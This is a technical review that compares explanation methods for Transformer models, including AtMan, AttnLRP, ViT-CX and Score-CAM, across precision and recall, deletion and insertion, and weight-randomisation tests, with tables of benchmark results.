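For their main image test, Deiseroth and colleagues used OpenImages photographs with outlines of objects from 350 classes. They kept roughly square images at least 200 pixels wide and high, and randomly chose up to 200 per class, for a total of 27,871. They gave each photograph to MAGMA-6B, followed by the words "This is a picture of". Each explanation method then produced a map for the name of the labelled object.

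They compared the maps with the outlines using versions of precision and recall that accept continuous values. If xᵢ is the relevance of image token i, and yᵢ is 1 for a token on the object and 0 for any other, then

precision = Σᵢ xᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ

recall = Σᵢ (xᵢ / max x) yᵢ / Σᵢ yᵢ

Precision is the share of the map's relevance that falls on the object, and recall is the average relevance of the object's tokens divided by the highest value on the map.

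Suppose an image has four tokens and the object covers the first two. A map with values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a precision of 1.5 / 2 = 75% and a recall of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75%. If the first value rises to 4, precision increases to 90%, but recall drops to 56% because the second token's value is now small relative to the first. A map with the same value everywhere has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

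The table includes a uniform map for comparison because its precision equals the labelled share of the image, which averages 56% in this test. "Input × gradient" multiplies each input by its gradient. The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf also uses gradients.

| Method | Precision | Difference from uniform map | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 65.5% | +9.5 | 15.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.5% | +4.5 | 10.7% |
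| Input × gradient | 59.1% | +3.1 | 10.8% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 58.3% | +2.3 | 11.7% |
| Uniform map | 56% | 0 | 100% |
| Grad-CAM | 55.2% | −0.8 | not given |
| Attention rollout | 43.6% | −12.4 | 1.3% |

AtMan leads Integrated Gradients by only 5 points and a uniform map by about 10. Even the larger lead is modest. If the object covered 56% of every image, then at AtMan's precision a token on the object would get about 1.5 times as much relevance as one outside it.

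The recall figures are harder to use, since a map with no information gets a perfect score. A recall of 15.7% means that the average object token is about a sixth as bright as the brightest token on the map, not that AtMan misses 84% of the object. A single extreme value can therefore sharply lower the score. With 144 tokens, about 81 of them on the object, a map that highlights only one correct token has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1.2%. Adding a positive constant to every token would raise a map's recall and move its precision towards 56%, the object's share of the tokens.

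The formulas also assume that relevance is never negative, but AtMan's scores can be. In the four-token example, changing the last two values to −0.25 would give a precision of 1.5 / 1 = 150%. Anyone repeating the test has to decide whether to set negative scores to zero or take their absolute values, and should report the choice.

AtMan's average precision was 70.2% on the half of the images with middling scores, almost 5 points above its average over all images. For Integrated Gradients, the two averages were nearly the same. AtMan therefore seems to fail badly on a minority of images, which would fit the bright tokens it sometimes leaves at the edge.

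### How much of the gain comes from grouping similar tokens

In the parameter sweep on a sample of OpenImages, AtMan's precision was about 58% when it suppressed one token at a time. That is roughly the same as the precision of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method in the main test, and lower than that of Integrated Gradients. AtMan had higher precision than the other methods only when it also suppressed similar tokens.

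Because this step gives similar patches similar relevance, the map tends to fill whole objects. It could therefore match an object's outline better without showing more accurately which patches the model uses. Averaging the Integrated Gradients map over the same groups of similar tokens would test this. If that map's precision rose to 65%, the grouping would explain AtMan's lead.

The comparison also favours AtMan because Deiseroth and colleagues tuned its two parameters on OpenImages and did not tune the other methods. But they helped the gradient methods by calculating relevance per token instead of per pixel. With per-pixel relevance, Integrated Gradients had a precision of only 46.1% and a recall of 0.3%.

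Even a perfect match with the outline would not establish that a map is faithful, since MAGMA may also use an object's surroundings.

### Larger models, BLIP and text

AtMan's precision fell slightly in larger versions of MAGMA, from 65.5% with 6 billion parameters to 64.8% with 13 billion and 63.6% with 30 billion. The models' accuracy on a standard test of questions about images rose from 60.0% to 62.6% and 64.2%. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that a larger model's explanations may be more complex and match human labels less well. They also used the same suppression settings for all three models, and these settings may suit the larger ones less.

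On BLIP, AtMan had a precision of 64.6% and a recall of 26.4%, compared with 59.7% and 20.2% for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. Both methods had much higher recall on BLIP than on MAGMA, so recall depends heavily on the model being explained.

The researchers also tried 10,000 questions from GQA, which tests reasoning about the objects in a picture. AtMan's precision was 52.4%, against 33.3% for Integrated Gradients, but its recall was slightly lower, at 24.3% against 27.0%. A language model makes a prediction after every word, so AtMan's forward passes also produce a separate map for each position in the question. For the question "Does the man ride a horse?", about a photograph of a man on a bicycle, the map at one position highlighted the man and the map at another highlighted the bicycle. The useful map is sometimes at a word other than the answer. When a model counted two animals,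 the map at "animals" showed them, rather than the map at "two".

For text, the AtMan paper used the language model GPT-J and SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph. AtMan's precision was 73.7%, against 72.7% for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, though their method had slightly higher recall. Answers average 3.4 tokens and paragraphs 152.7, so a uniform map would have a precision of only about 2%. Both methods clearly find the answer, with little difference between them. Finding an answer in a paragraph and finding an object in a photograph are different tasks with very different baselines, so AtMan's much higher precision on text than on images doesn't mean that it works better on text.

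### Memory and running time

Deiseroth and colleagues found that, on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, AtMan used only slightly more memory than a plain forward pass. The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on long prompts and large models. Even after the researchers reduced its memory use, it still needed too much for a model with 34 billion parameters.

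In a more practical test, AtMan and the gradient method explained whole images of 144 tokens, in prompts that averaged 165 tokens. AtMan took between one and three seconds of computing time, about ten times as long as the gradient method. Each model was divided into four stages that could work at the same time, and AtMan ran in batches of 16.

AtMan can run its suppressed passes in batches because they don't depend on one another. Each copy of the prompt in a batch has a different token suppressed, so 144 tokens need nine batches of 16. The copies share the model's weights, but each needs memory for its own intermediate results. AtMan used little extra memory in runs with one copy at a time, so batching for speed loses some of that advantage. Spreading the batches over several machines shortens the wait further but doesn't reduce the total computation.

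Suppressing tokens in chunks reduces the number of passes, for text as well as for images. The researchers split an employment contract of about 500 tokens at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and". This gave about 50 chunks, and therefore about 50 suppressed passes instead of 500. When they asked which country the contract was based on, AtMan highlighted the chunk that mentions Michigan. But each chunk gets a single score, so the map can't show which word within it mattered.

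### AttnLRP's comparison on vision Transformers

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested AtMan on ordinary ViT classifiers as one of several methods they compared with their own, AttnLRP. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class logit and passes it backward through the network as relevance. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. AttnLRP adds rules for the steps in attention that this division can't handle. For example, where an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the relevance. The method needs one backward pass, however many tokens there are.

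The test used 3,200 random ImageNet images. Achtibat and colleagues set pixels to zero, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and recorded the class logit as they went. A map's score is the average logit in the second run minus the average in the first. Higher is better because a good map makes the logit fall early in the first run and late in the second.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
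|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Random map | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

AtMan scored far below AttnLRP on all three models, and on ViT-L/32 it scored only slightly better than a random map. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, also scored better than AtMan on every model.

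When the least relevant pixels were removed first on ViT-B/16, the average logit was 6.27 for AtMan and 6.22 for gradient-weighted rollout, so both were about equally good at finding unimportant areas. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it was 5.57 for AtMan and 4.01 for rollout, so AtMan's brightest areas were much less important to the model than rollout's.

A random map had an average logit of 4.71 in both runs, so removing AtMan's most relevant pixels did less damage than removing random ones. This comparison makes AtMan look worse than it is, because randomly chosen single pixels probably spoil every patch early on, whereas AtMan's map removes whole patches and leaves the others intact. The difference between the two runs partly corrects for this. Gradient-weighted rollout is a fairer comparison because it also works with patches.

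Achtibat and colleagues tuned AtMan for this test, choosing f = 1.0 and a similarity threshold of 0.1 for all three models instead of the original 0.9 and 0.7. With the new settings, AtMan multiplies the chosen token's attention logits by 0 and those of a token with a similarity of 0.5 by 0.5. It weakens every token with a similarity of at least 0.1, so on an ordinary ViT it could easily weaken too much of the image to locate the evidence.

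The test may disadvantage AtMan in two ways. It removes pixels, while AtMan measures the effect of suppressing attention. It also uses the class logit, while AtMan's relevance depends on the probability and therefore on the other classes. But an explanation should be informative about the image, and these differences seem too small to explain why AtMan's score on ViT-B/16 is almost nine times lower than AttnLRP's.

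AttnLRP needed careful tuning as well. To reduce noise on ViTs, it uses an extra rule that gives more weight to positive contributions. Without this rule, its score on ViT-B/16 fell from 6.19 to 2.79, which is close to gradient-weighted rollout's score but still four times AtMan's.

On text, too, AtMan was better at finding an answer than at predicting the effect of removing tokens. Achtibat and colleagues used a later version of SQuAD to measure how well the positive part of each map overlaps the answer. On the language model Mixtral 8x7B, AtMan had the best overlap of all methods, 0.83 against 0.72 for AttnLRP. The highest point of AttnLRP's map was on the answer more often, though (96% against 86%). When they removed tokens from Wikipedia articles and measured the effect on LLaMA 2-7B's prediction of the next word, AtMan scored only 3.31, against 10.93 for AttnLRP. On the task of judging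 whether film reviews were positive, AtMan's maps did no better than a random map.

AtMan kept its memory advantage in this comparison. With four 40 GB graphics cards, a method of its kind could explain LLaMA 2-70B with a context of 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP ran out of memory. So AtMan remains an option when a backward pass doesn't fit in memory, but these results favour AttnLRP on a ViT classifier, where the backward pass fits.

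AtMan's need for tuning is also a practical problem. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, object to methods such as Integrated Gradients because they have settings that a user can't tune without knowing the correct explanation. AtMan has the same weakness, and its best settings differed widely between MAGMA and the ViTs.

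### Blocking attention in newer image-and-text models

More recent work on image-and-text models uses interventions much like AtMan's, often with complete masking instead of partial suppression. The closest example is *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), in which Kang, Han and colleagues study models that write out long chains of reasoning about an image, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They want to show which part of the image each step depends on.

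They first divide the image into regions, typically 16 to 128, by grouping similar features from DINOv3, a separate vision model. They then block all attention to a region, in every layer and head, and measure how far the log-probability of the model's text falls. This is the same quantity as AtMan's rise in loss. The regions don't overlap, so each patch belongs to only one region, whereas in AtMan each token has its own group of similar tokens.

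Repeating these tests while a model writes thousands of tokens would be too slow for a live display, so Kang, Han and colleagues use them to train a fast estimator. It takes the average attention from a reasoning step to a region in each head of each layer, and learns one weight per head to predict the effect of blocking that region. Training uses 2,000 examples, with 32 random combinations of blocked regions for each, and takes about four and a half hours on one graphics card.

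On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the estimator took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.60 seconds for AttnLRP. Its average scores on two measures of faithfulness were 0.72 and 1.00, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for AttnLRP. Plain attention, averaged over all heads and layers, scored 0.40 and 0.29. Attention weights can thus be a poor explanation by themselves and still contain enough information to predict the result of an intervention. The comparison may favour the estimator, because it was trained to predict the effects of blocking attention. AtMan was not tested.

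Other researchers block the whole image to find out when a model relies on it. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes experiments, some of them on InternVL3-14B, that cut the attention from the answer's tokens to all image tokens, starting at a chosen layer or a chosen point in the answer. The answer's tokens can still attend to earlier text tokens that already hold information from the image, so if the answer stays the same, the model may be using that stored copy. AtMan leaves less opportunity for such copies because it suppresses an image token from the first layer on.

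Blocking attention can also show that a token with a lot of attention is unimportant. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B give high attention to a few image tokens whatever word they are processing. These tokens often lie on irrelevant parts of the picture, and removing them barely changed the quality of the answers. A map of attention weights would highlight these tokens, but a removal test should give them little relevance. Moving the attention from these tokens to the rest of the image, in heads that focus on visual information, improved the models' results on a range of tasks without retraining.

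*V-SEAM* (2025) reports similar gains from changing whole attention heads instead of the attention to particular tokens. It strengthens the heads that help LLaVA and InstructBLIP answer questions about images and weakens those that interfere.

However, changing a model's attention doesn't always change what it writes. *TAB* (2024) describes a test of a model that captions the differences between two images. Its researchers trained one attention layer with 12 heads to focus on the part that had changed, then edited the layer's attention by hand. The captions didn't follow the edits, perhaps because information reached the output by other routes. Editing did work in a version with a single head that they had designed as a bottleneck.

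## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, as AtMan did. The same can happen with two removal tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares nine methods on 200 photographs of birds. B-cos ViT, a Transformer designed to be interpretable, has the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. A map therefore needs more than one test, and each test needs a control that shows what score a useless map would get.

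### A test procedure

1. Choose the class, the score (logit or probability), the baselines and the method's settings before looking at any maps.
2. For each image, make two control maps. One has a random value for each patch, and the other is brightest in the centre and fades towards the edges.
3. Run deletion and insertion on the method's map and on both controls. Do this with two baselines, such as black and noise, and then again by dropping tokens.
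4. Randomise the model's weights, make the map again and compare it with the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random seeds.

The third step takes 900 forward passes per image (3 maps × 2 tests × 3 kinds of removal × 50 steps per curve).

The first step stops researchers from picking the combination that looks best, which is tempting when one photograph can give 156 different heatmaps. It also keeps the target consistent. If the model mistakes a wolf for a husky, a map for "husky" explains the mistake, while a map for "wolf" shows which parts of the image supported the right answer. An average over both kinds of map is hard to interpret.

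If the method's map doesn't beat the random one, its brightest patches matter no more to the model than any others. The cause may be a programming error, such as a token grid shifted by one cell. Testing the inverted map also helps. If it scores better than the original, the masks may be hiding the evidence, as Score-CAM's masks seemed to do for the dogsled.

A map that beats the random control but not the centred one may do so only because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Images with objects near the edge can settle this, because the centred map should do badly on them but a faithful map should not.

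Every measure needs such controls. Poppi and colleagues built "Fake-CAM", a nearly uniform map, to show that average drop is a flawed measure. Fake-CAM also beat Score-CAM on average increase, scoring 45.5% against 24.8% on VGG-16.

If a map scores well with one baseline and badly with the other, its score depends on how the replacement content affects the model. If it scores well with both but badly when tokens are dropped, the difference may come from the outline of the painted region or from the effect of the incomplete sequence on the model. Predictions start to drift when about a quarter of the tokens are missing, so it is worth comparing the first 49 removals separately from the rest of the curve.

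A good deletion score with a poor insertion score suggests that the map highlights a few sensitive pixels but not enough evidence for the class. According to *Keeping Parts Honest*, maps score better on both tests when they concentrate on the few pixels to which the model is most sensitive. Removing whole patches reduces this advantage. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and averages over five seeds. On ImageNet, its own method, BiCAM, scored better than a rival, AGCAM, when the least important patches were removed first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better), but slightly worse when the most important were removed first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). Reporting only the difference between the two orders would hide this.

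Average drop has the same gap, because it only tests whether the highlighted region is enough. *DD-CAM* (2026), which compares a new method with Score-CAM and others, adds the reverse test, which masks the highlighted region and measures how far the confidence falls.

If the map changes with the random seed, the method needs more masks or an average over several runs. Any difference between two regions that is smaller than the variation between runs should be ignored.

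### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the fourth step in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively, layer after layer, or in one layer at a time with the others intact. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, despite doing well on other measures. It also describes a companion test, which trains a second model on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from the original model's.

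*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cumulative version to HiT, an image classifier built from Transformer layers, starting with the deepest layer. The rank correlation between the original and new maps was low, as desired. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was higher, so the choice of measure affects how convincing the result looks.

Randomising only the final classifier is an informative test for methods that build masks from feature maps. The feature maps and masks stay the same, and only the scores change. If the heatmap hardly changes, it mostly shows where the masks are bright.

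Score-CAM with probabilities is likely to have this problem. In the earlier example of a dog on grass, the three feature maps had weights of 0.457, 0.338 and 0.205. A random classifier would give all three masked images about the same probability, so each weight would become about 0.333. The four cells of the saliency map would change from 5.9, 2.7, 1.0 and 2.1 to 4.7, 2.7, 1.7 and 3.3. The two saliency maps have a Pearson correlation of 0.92, even though the second contains no information about what the classifier learned.

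ViT-CX should do better, because if all masks have the same score, dividing by coverage gives every pixel the same value. AtMan groups similar tokens by their embeddings at the input, so randomising later layers doesn't change the groups, and the map may still show the outline of an object.

A method can also fail this test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original tests discarded the sign of each value. Suppose a map gives two patches values of 2 and −2, and randomising the weights changes them to −2 and 2. The map has reversed, but its absolute values are unchanged.

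The task matters too. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, even a drawing of its edges resembles a correct map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test on these images. The test gave no reason to prefer either, so passing it doesn't show that a map is correct.

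### When the test and the method remove pixels the same way

Deletion, insertion and average drop hide pixels and measure the class score, just as Score-CAM and ViT-CX do. If the black squares themselves change the model's output, that change affects both the method and the test, and the map can score well for showing the effect of the squares.

In the goldfish example, hiding the fish barely lowered the probability until ViT-CX added noise. A deletion test that leaves a flat silhouette would therefore give a poor score to a map that correctly ranked the fish first. If the test added noise to the hidden region, the same map would score very well.

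*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. RISE, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and "input × gradient" all get the best possible deletion score when the test sets pixels to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best when it adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead.

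Suppose the first pixel has a value of 1 and a weight of 1, and the second has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 1 × 1 = 1, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the second. The first pixel therefore matters more when pixels are set to zero, but the second matters more when noise is added, although the model and image are the same.

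Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50. The ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline, and they found the same instability on a ViT. The ranking by insertion score was more stable across 11 baselines, but they don't consider it more reliable. Insertion starts from an image containing only the baseline, and 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represents very differently from ordinary photographs, while 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to normal ones. The stable insertion ranking may therefore mainly show which maps get the model out of that unusual state fastest.

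They also ran the network on the baselines alone. An empty image should give every class about the same logit, but for most baselines the network confidently predicted particular classes. This check takes a single forward pass, or a few for random noise, and can rule out a bad baseline before the longer tests.

None of the existing baselines tested both removed the content well and kept the images close to normal. The proposed alternative is an image optimised separately for each model so that the model's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros.

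How a program applies a mask can also matter as much as the mask's colour. *T-TAME* (2024), which trains a small network to produce saliency maps, gives an average drop on VGG-16 of 7.8% with one masking procedure and 17.0% with another.

One argument for a shared intervention is that it measures exactly what the method claims to measure. If a map is supposed to show what happens when patches turn black, turning patches black is the right test. This argument holds when the user cares about the intervention itself. Someone who publishes photographs with black bars over faces may want to know how the bars affect a classifier, and an engineer may want to drop tokens to save computation. In both cases, the model's reaction to the gap is part of what the user wants to know.

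The defence fails when someone uses the map to make a claim about the scene, for example that the model recognised the fish by its fins. Black pixels are then only a substitute for a photograph without fins. If the method and the test both use black pixels, their agreement doesn't show that black pixels are a good substitute. A map that outperforms its controls with black pixels, noise and dropped tokens is better evidence, because the model's reaction to one particular replacement can't explain all three results.

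### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

A method can do badly on a test even when both use the same intervention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculated the exact effect of removing each word token from film reviews by masking the attention to it in BERT, a language model. The study then removed many tokens in order of these leave-one-out scores, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the gap between the two results. On the longer reviews, this gap was only 3.14 for leave-one-out, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP, which had done much better than AtMan on ViTs.

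The test removes many tokens together, whereas leave-one-out removes one at a time. Film reviews often repeat their verdict, so removing a single token may change the model's output little, as with the two dog faces. A method can therefore predict the effect of every single removal perfectly and still lose a test of cumulative removal.

AttnLRP, by contrast, did well in the cumulative test, but its scores had an average correlation with leave-one-out of only 0.22 on the shorter reviews and 0.25 on the longer ones. You et al. give two likely reasons.

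AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a multiplication, so its explanation can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the output is the same. Suppose a network calculates 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets a relevance of 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs 24 in either order, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, two small attention networks computed the same function in different orders, and the correlation between their AttnLRP maps was only 0.79.

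The second reason is the softmax, which AttnLRP approximates with a straight line near the current logits. Removing a token is a large change, so the approximation can be far off. An older variant, CP-LRP, avoids this by treating the attention weights as fixed and passing relevance only through the value vectors. This raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on the shorter reviews, with the largest gains in the middle and later layers. On the longer reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26.

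These experiments used BERT and small digit classifiers, so the correlations may differ on a ViT. Still, they are a reason not to generalize from AttnLRP's lead over AtMan, which came from a test that removes tokens cumulatively. AtMan measures something close to the effect of removing a single token or a group of similar ones, and AttnLRP may not predict that effect better. One could check this for ViT-B/16 with 197 forward passes per image.

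### A benchmark of 13 methods on eight models

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues applies the same settings to 13 methods and eight networks. It uses 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet, and explains the class each network predicts. It omits Score-CAM, ViT-CX and AtMan but includes RISE, Occlusion and LIME, which also remove parts of the image.

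The table gives some of the results for ViT-B/16. "Energy on object" is the share of a map's total saliency that falls inside the object's exact outline, and "sensitivity" measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Pointing game | Energy on object | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | not scored | 1.68 |
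| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not scored | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | not scored | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.73 | not scored | 0.19 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | not scored | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Random | about 0.61 | 0.18 | not given |

The pointing-game scores look high because the target is a box around the object, and the average box covers 59% of the image. A random point should therefore score about 0.6, and it scored 0.61 when measured. RISE's score of 0.73 closes 31% of the gap between random pointing and a perfect score. Occlusion closes 38%, LIME 67% and Grad-CAM 82%. These percentages may still be too high, because the boxes are mostly central and a point at the centre would probably score better than a random one.

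The exact outlines cover only 18% of the image on average, which makes the test much stricter. Grad-CAM's perfect pointing-game score of 1.00 on Swin-B falls to 0.51, meaning that about half of its saliency lies off the object. No method scored above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude from this that much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead came from the large boxes. On ViT-B/16, however, Grad-CAM kept a clear lead, scoring 0.56 to VarGrad's 0.40.

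The pointing game scores a saliency map by its highest point alone, so a few extreme values in the wrong place can ruin the score of an otherwise reasonable map. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of Grad-CAM++ landed in the box less often than a random point did, yet 44% of its saliency was on the object, more than twice the random share.

The benchmark didn't calculate energy on the object for RISE, Occlusion or LIME because of how much computation they require, so it is unclear whether LIME's large lead over RISE would hold on the stricter test.

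RISE was much more stable than LIME, with a sensitivity of 0.19 against 1.68. This may be partly because RISE's maps were almost flat. On a measure of concentration, where 0 means all pixels have the same value, RISE scored 0.02 and LIME 0.87. A completely flat map would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. Nishankar and colleagues make this point about attention rollout, the most stable method on ViT-B/16. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) likewise concludes that stability has to be read together with deletion and insertion scores. The benchmark also used only one random seed, so it doesn't measure how much RISE's maps would change with new masks.

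Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 when the researchers reran it on 100 images with their own simplified code. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. This drop is larger than the gap between most of the methods in the table.

The benchmark's main measure of faithfulness, faithfulness correlation, tests whether hiding random sets of pixels changes the output more when the sets have more saliency. The average correlations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57).

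The settings help to explain this. Each set had 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, which is probably too few to affect a ViT much. With only 20 sets per image, the correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23, even if saliency and output were unrelated. In the benchmark, the standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) had a similar difficulty with 300 chest X-rays. Its three methods averaged 0.07, 0.10 and 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18.

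A second measure, which hides pixels in groups of 448, ranked RISE (0.089) and Occlusion (0.079) highest on ViT-B/16 and gave LIME a negative score (−0.051). This nearly reverses their order in the pointing game. But the overall differences between methods were not quite significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.055).

A method's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The pointing-game rankings of the methods had an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention, the correlation was only 0.17. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score of a random point. The networks also differ in size, so architecture may not be the only cause. Still, it is safer to test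 a method on the network it is meant to explain than to rely on a published ranking.

### Later comparisons that include Score-CAM and ViT-CX

In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026), Sahar, Madni and colleagues compared both methods with ADAPT-CAM, their own gradient-based method. They used 500 ImageNet images and two Transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, which learned its features without labels. Each curve tracked the probability of the predicted class over 50 steps.

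| Method | ViT-B/16, deletion | ViT-B/16, insertion | DINOv2, deletion | DINOv2, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.352 | 0.754 | 0.104 | 0.875 |
| RISE | 0.484 | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.758 |
| Attention rollout | 0.494 | 0.727 | 0.319 | 0.840 |
| ViT-CX | 0.544 | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.775 |
| Score-CAM | 0.580 | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.736 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.533 | 0.786 |

Here ViT-CX has no clear advantage over Score-CAM. On ViT-B/16 it scores 0.036 better on deletion and 0.023 worse on insertion. Each score has a standard error of 0.015 to 0.018, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On DINOv2 it is worse on deletion and better on insertion. RISE beats both methods by a wide margin on ViT-B/16, although ViT-CX beat RISE on every test in the original ViT-CX paper.

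ViT-CX did better on a second dataset, Oxford 102 Flowers. On ViT-B/16, its deletion score was 0.441 against 0.551 for Score-CAM, and its insertion score was 0.758 against 0.653. RISE again did better than both, scoring 0.364 on deletion and 0.774 on insertion.

Attention rollout's good results are a reason to be cautious about the tests, because rollout gives the same map for every class in an image. It can score well on photographs with one main object because finding that object is enough. Testing whether a map is specific to a class requires images with objects from two classes and a map for each class.

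The paper also doesn't state the replacement colour. A difference in colour may explain why ViT-CX's deletion score was 0.544 here and 0.161 in the original paper, while its insertion score was almost the same (0.619 and 0.620). Sahar and colleagues write that they took the Transformers' feature maps from the patch tokens at the output of the last layer. In a standard ViT-B/16, this would give Grad-CAM and ADAPT-CAM blank maps, so the team must have used a different layer or a model that averages its patch tokens. Nobody can repeat the comparison exactly without knowing which.

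In July 2026, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, compared eleven methods, including ViT-CX but not Score-CAM. Their own method, GradSkip, passes relevance backward through the network. They report the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better, for three kinds of replacement. These are some of the results for ViT-B on 5,000 ImageNet images:

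| Method | Mean colour | Black | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| ViT-CX | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

ViT-CX ranks ninth of eleven with mean-colour replacement, fifth with black and fourth with random replacement. It seems to gain from the random replacement test because the test resembles the method, which also uses random noise.

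However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.28 matches the doubtful figure in the TIS paper, where the separate insertion and deletion scores imply 0.31, which would rank ViT-CX sixth. On DeiT-B, ViT-CX scored 0.31, 0.31 and 0.30, with no gain from random replacement.

The DeiT-B pointing-game scores for TIS, ViT-CX and RISE are also identical to those in the TIS paper. Buratti and colleagues write that they tuned every method, but the exact match suggests that they reused some of the older results. Their ImageNet figures should therefore not count as independent confirmation that TIS beats ViT-CX.

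Their results on BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, don't have this problem, since the TIS comparison used ImageNet. On BloodMNIST, ViT-CX scored 0.18, 0.16 and 0.20 with ViT-B, at or near the bottom of the eleven methods, while TIS scored 0.44, 0.45 and 0.38. On this evidence, ViT-CX's good results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images.

The two 2026 comparisons that include AttnLRP report very different pointing-game scores for it on ViT-B. The score was 0.48 in the paper by Buratti and colleagues and 0.83 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map, so strong evidence against a class counts as a bright spot. The two tests also use different images and boxes. A difference this large is a good reason to run the controls on one's own model and images.
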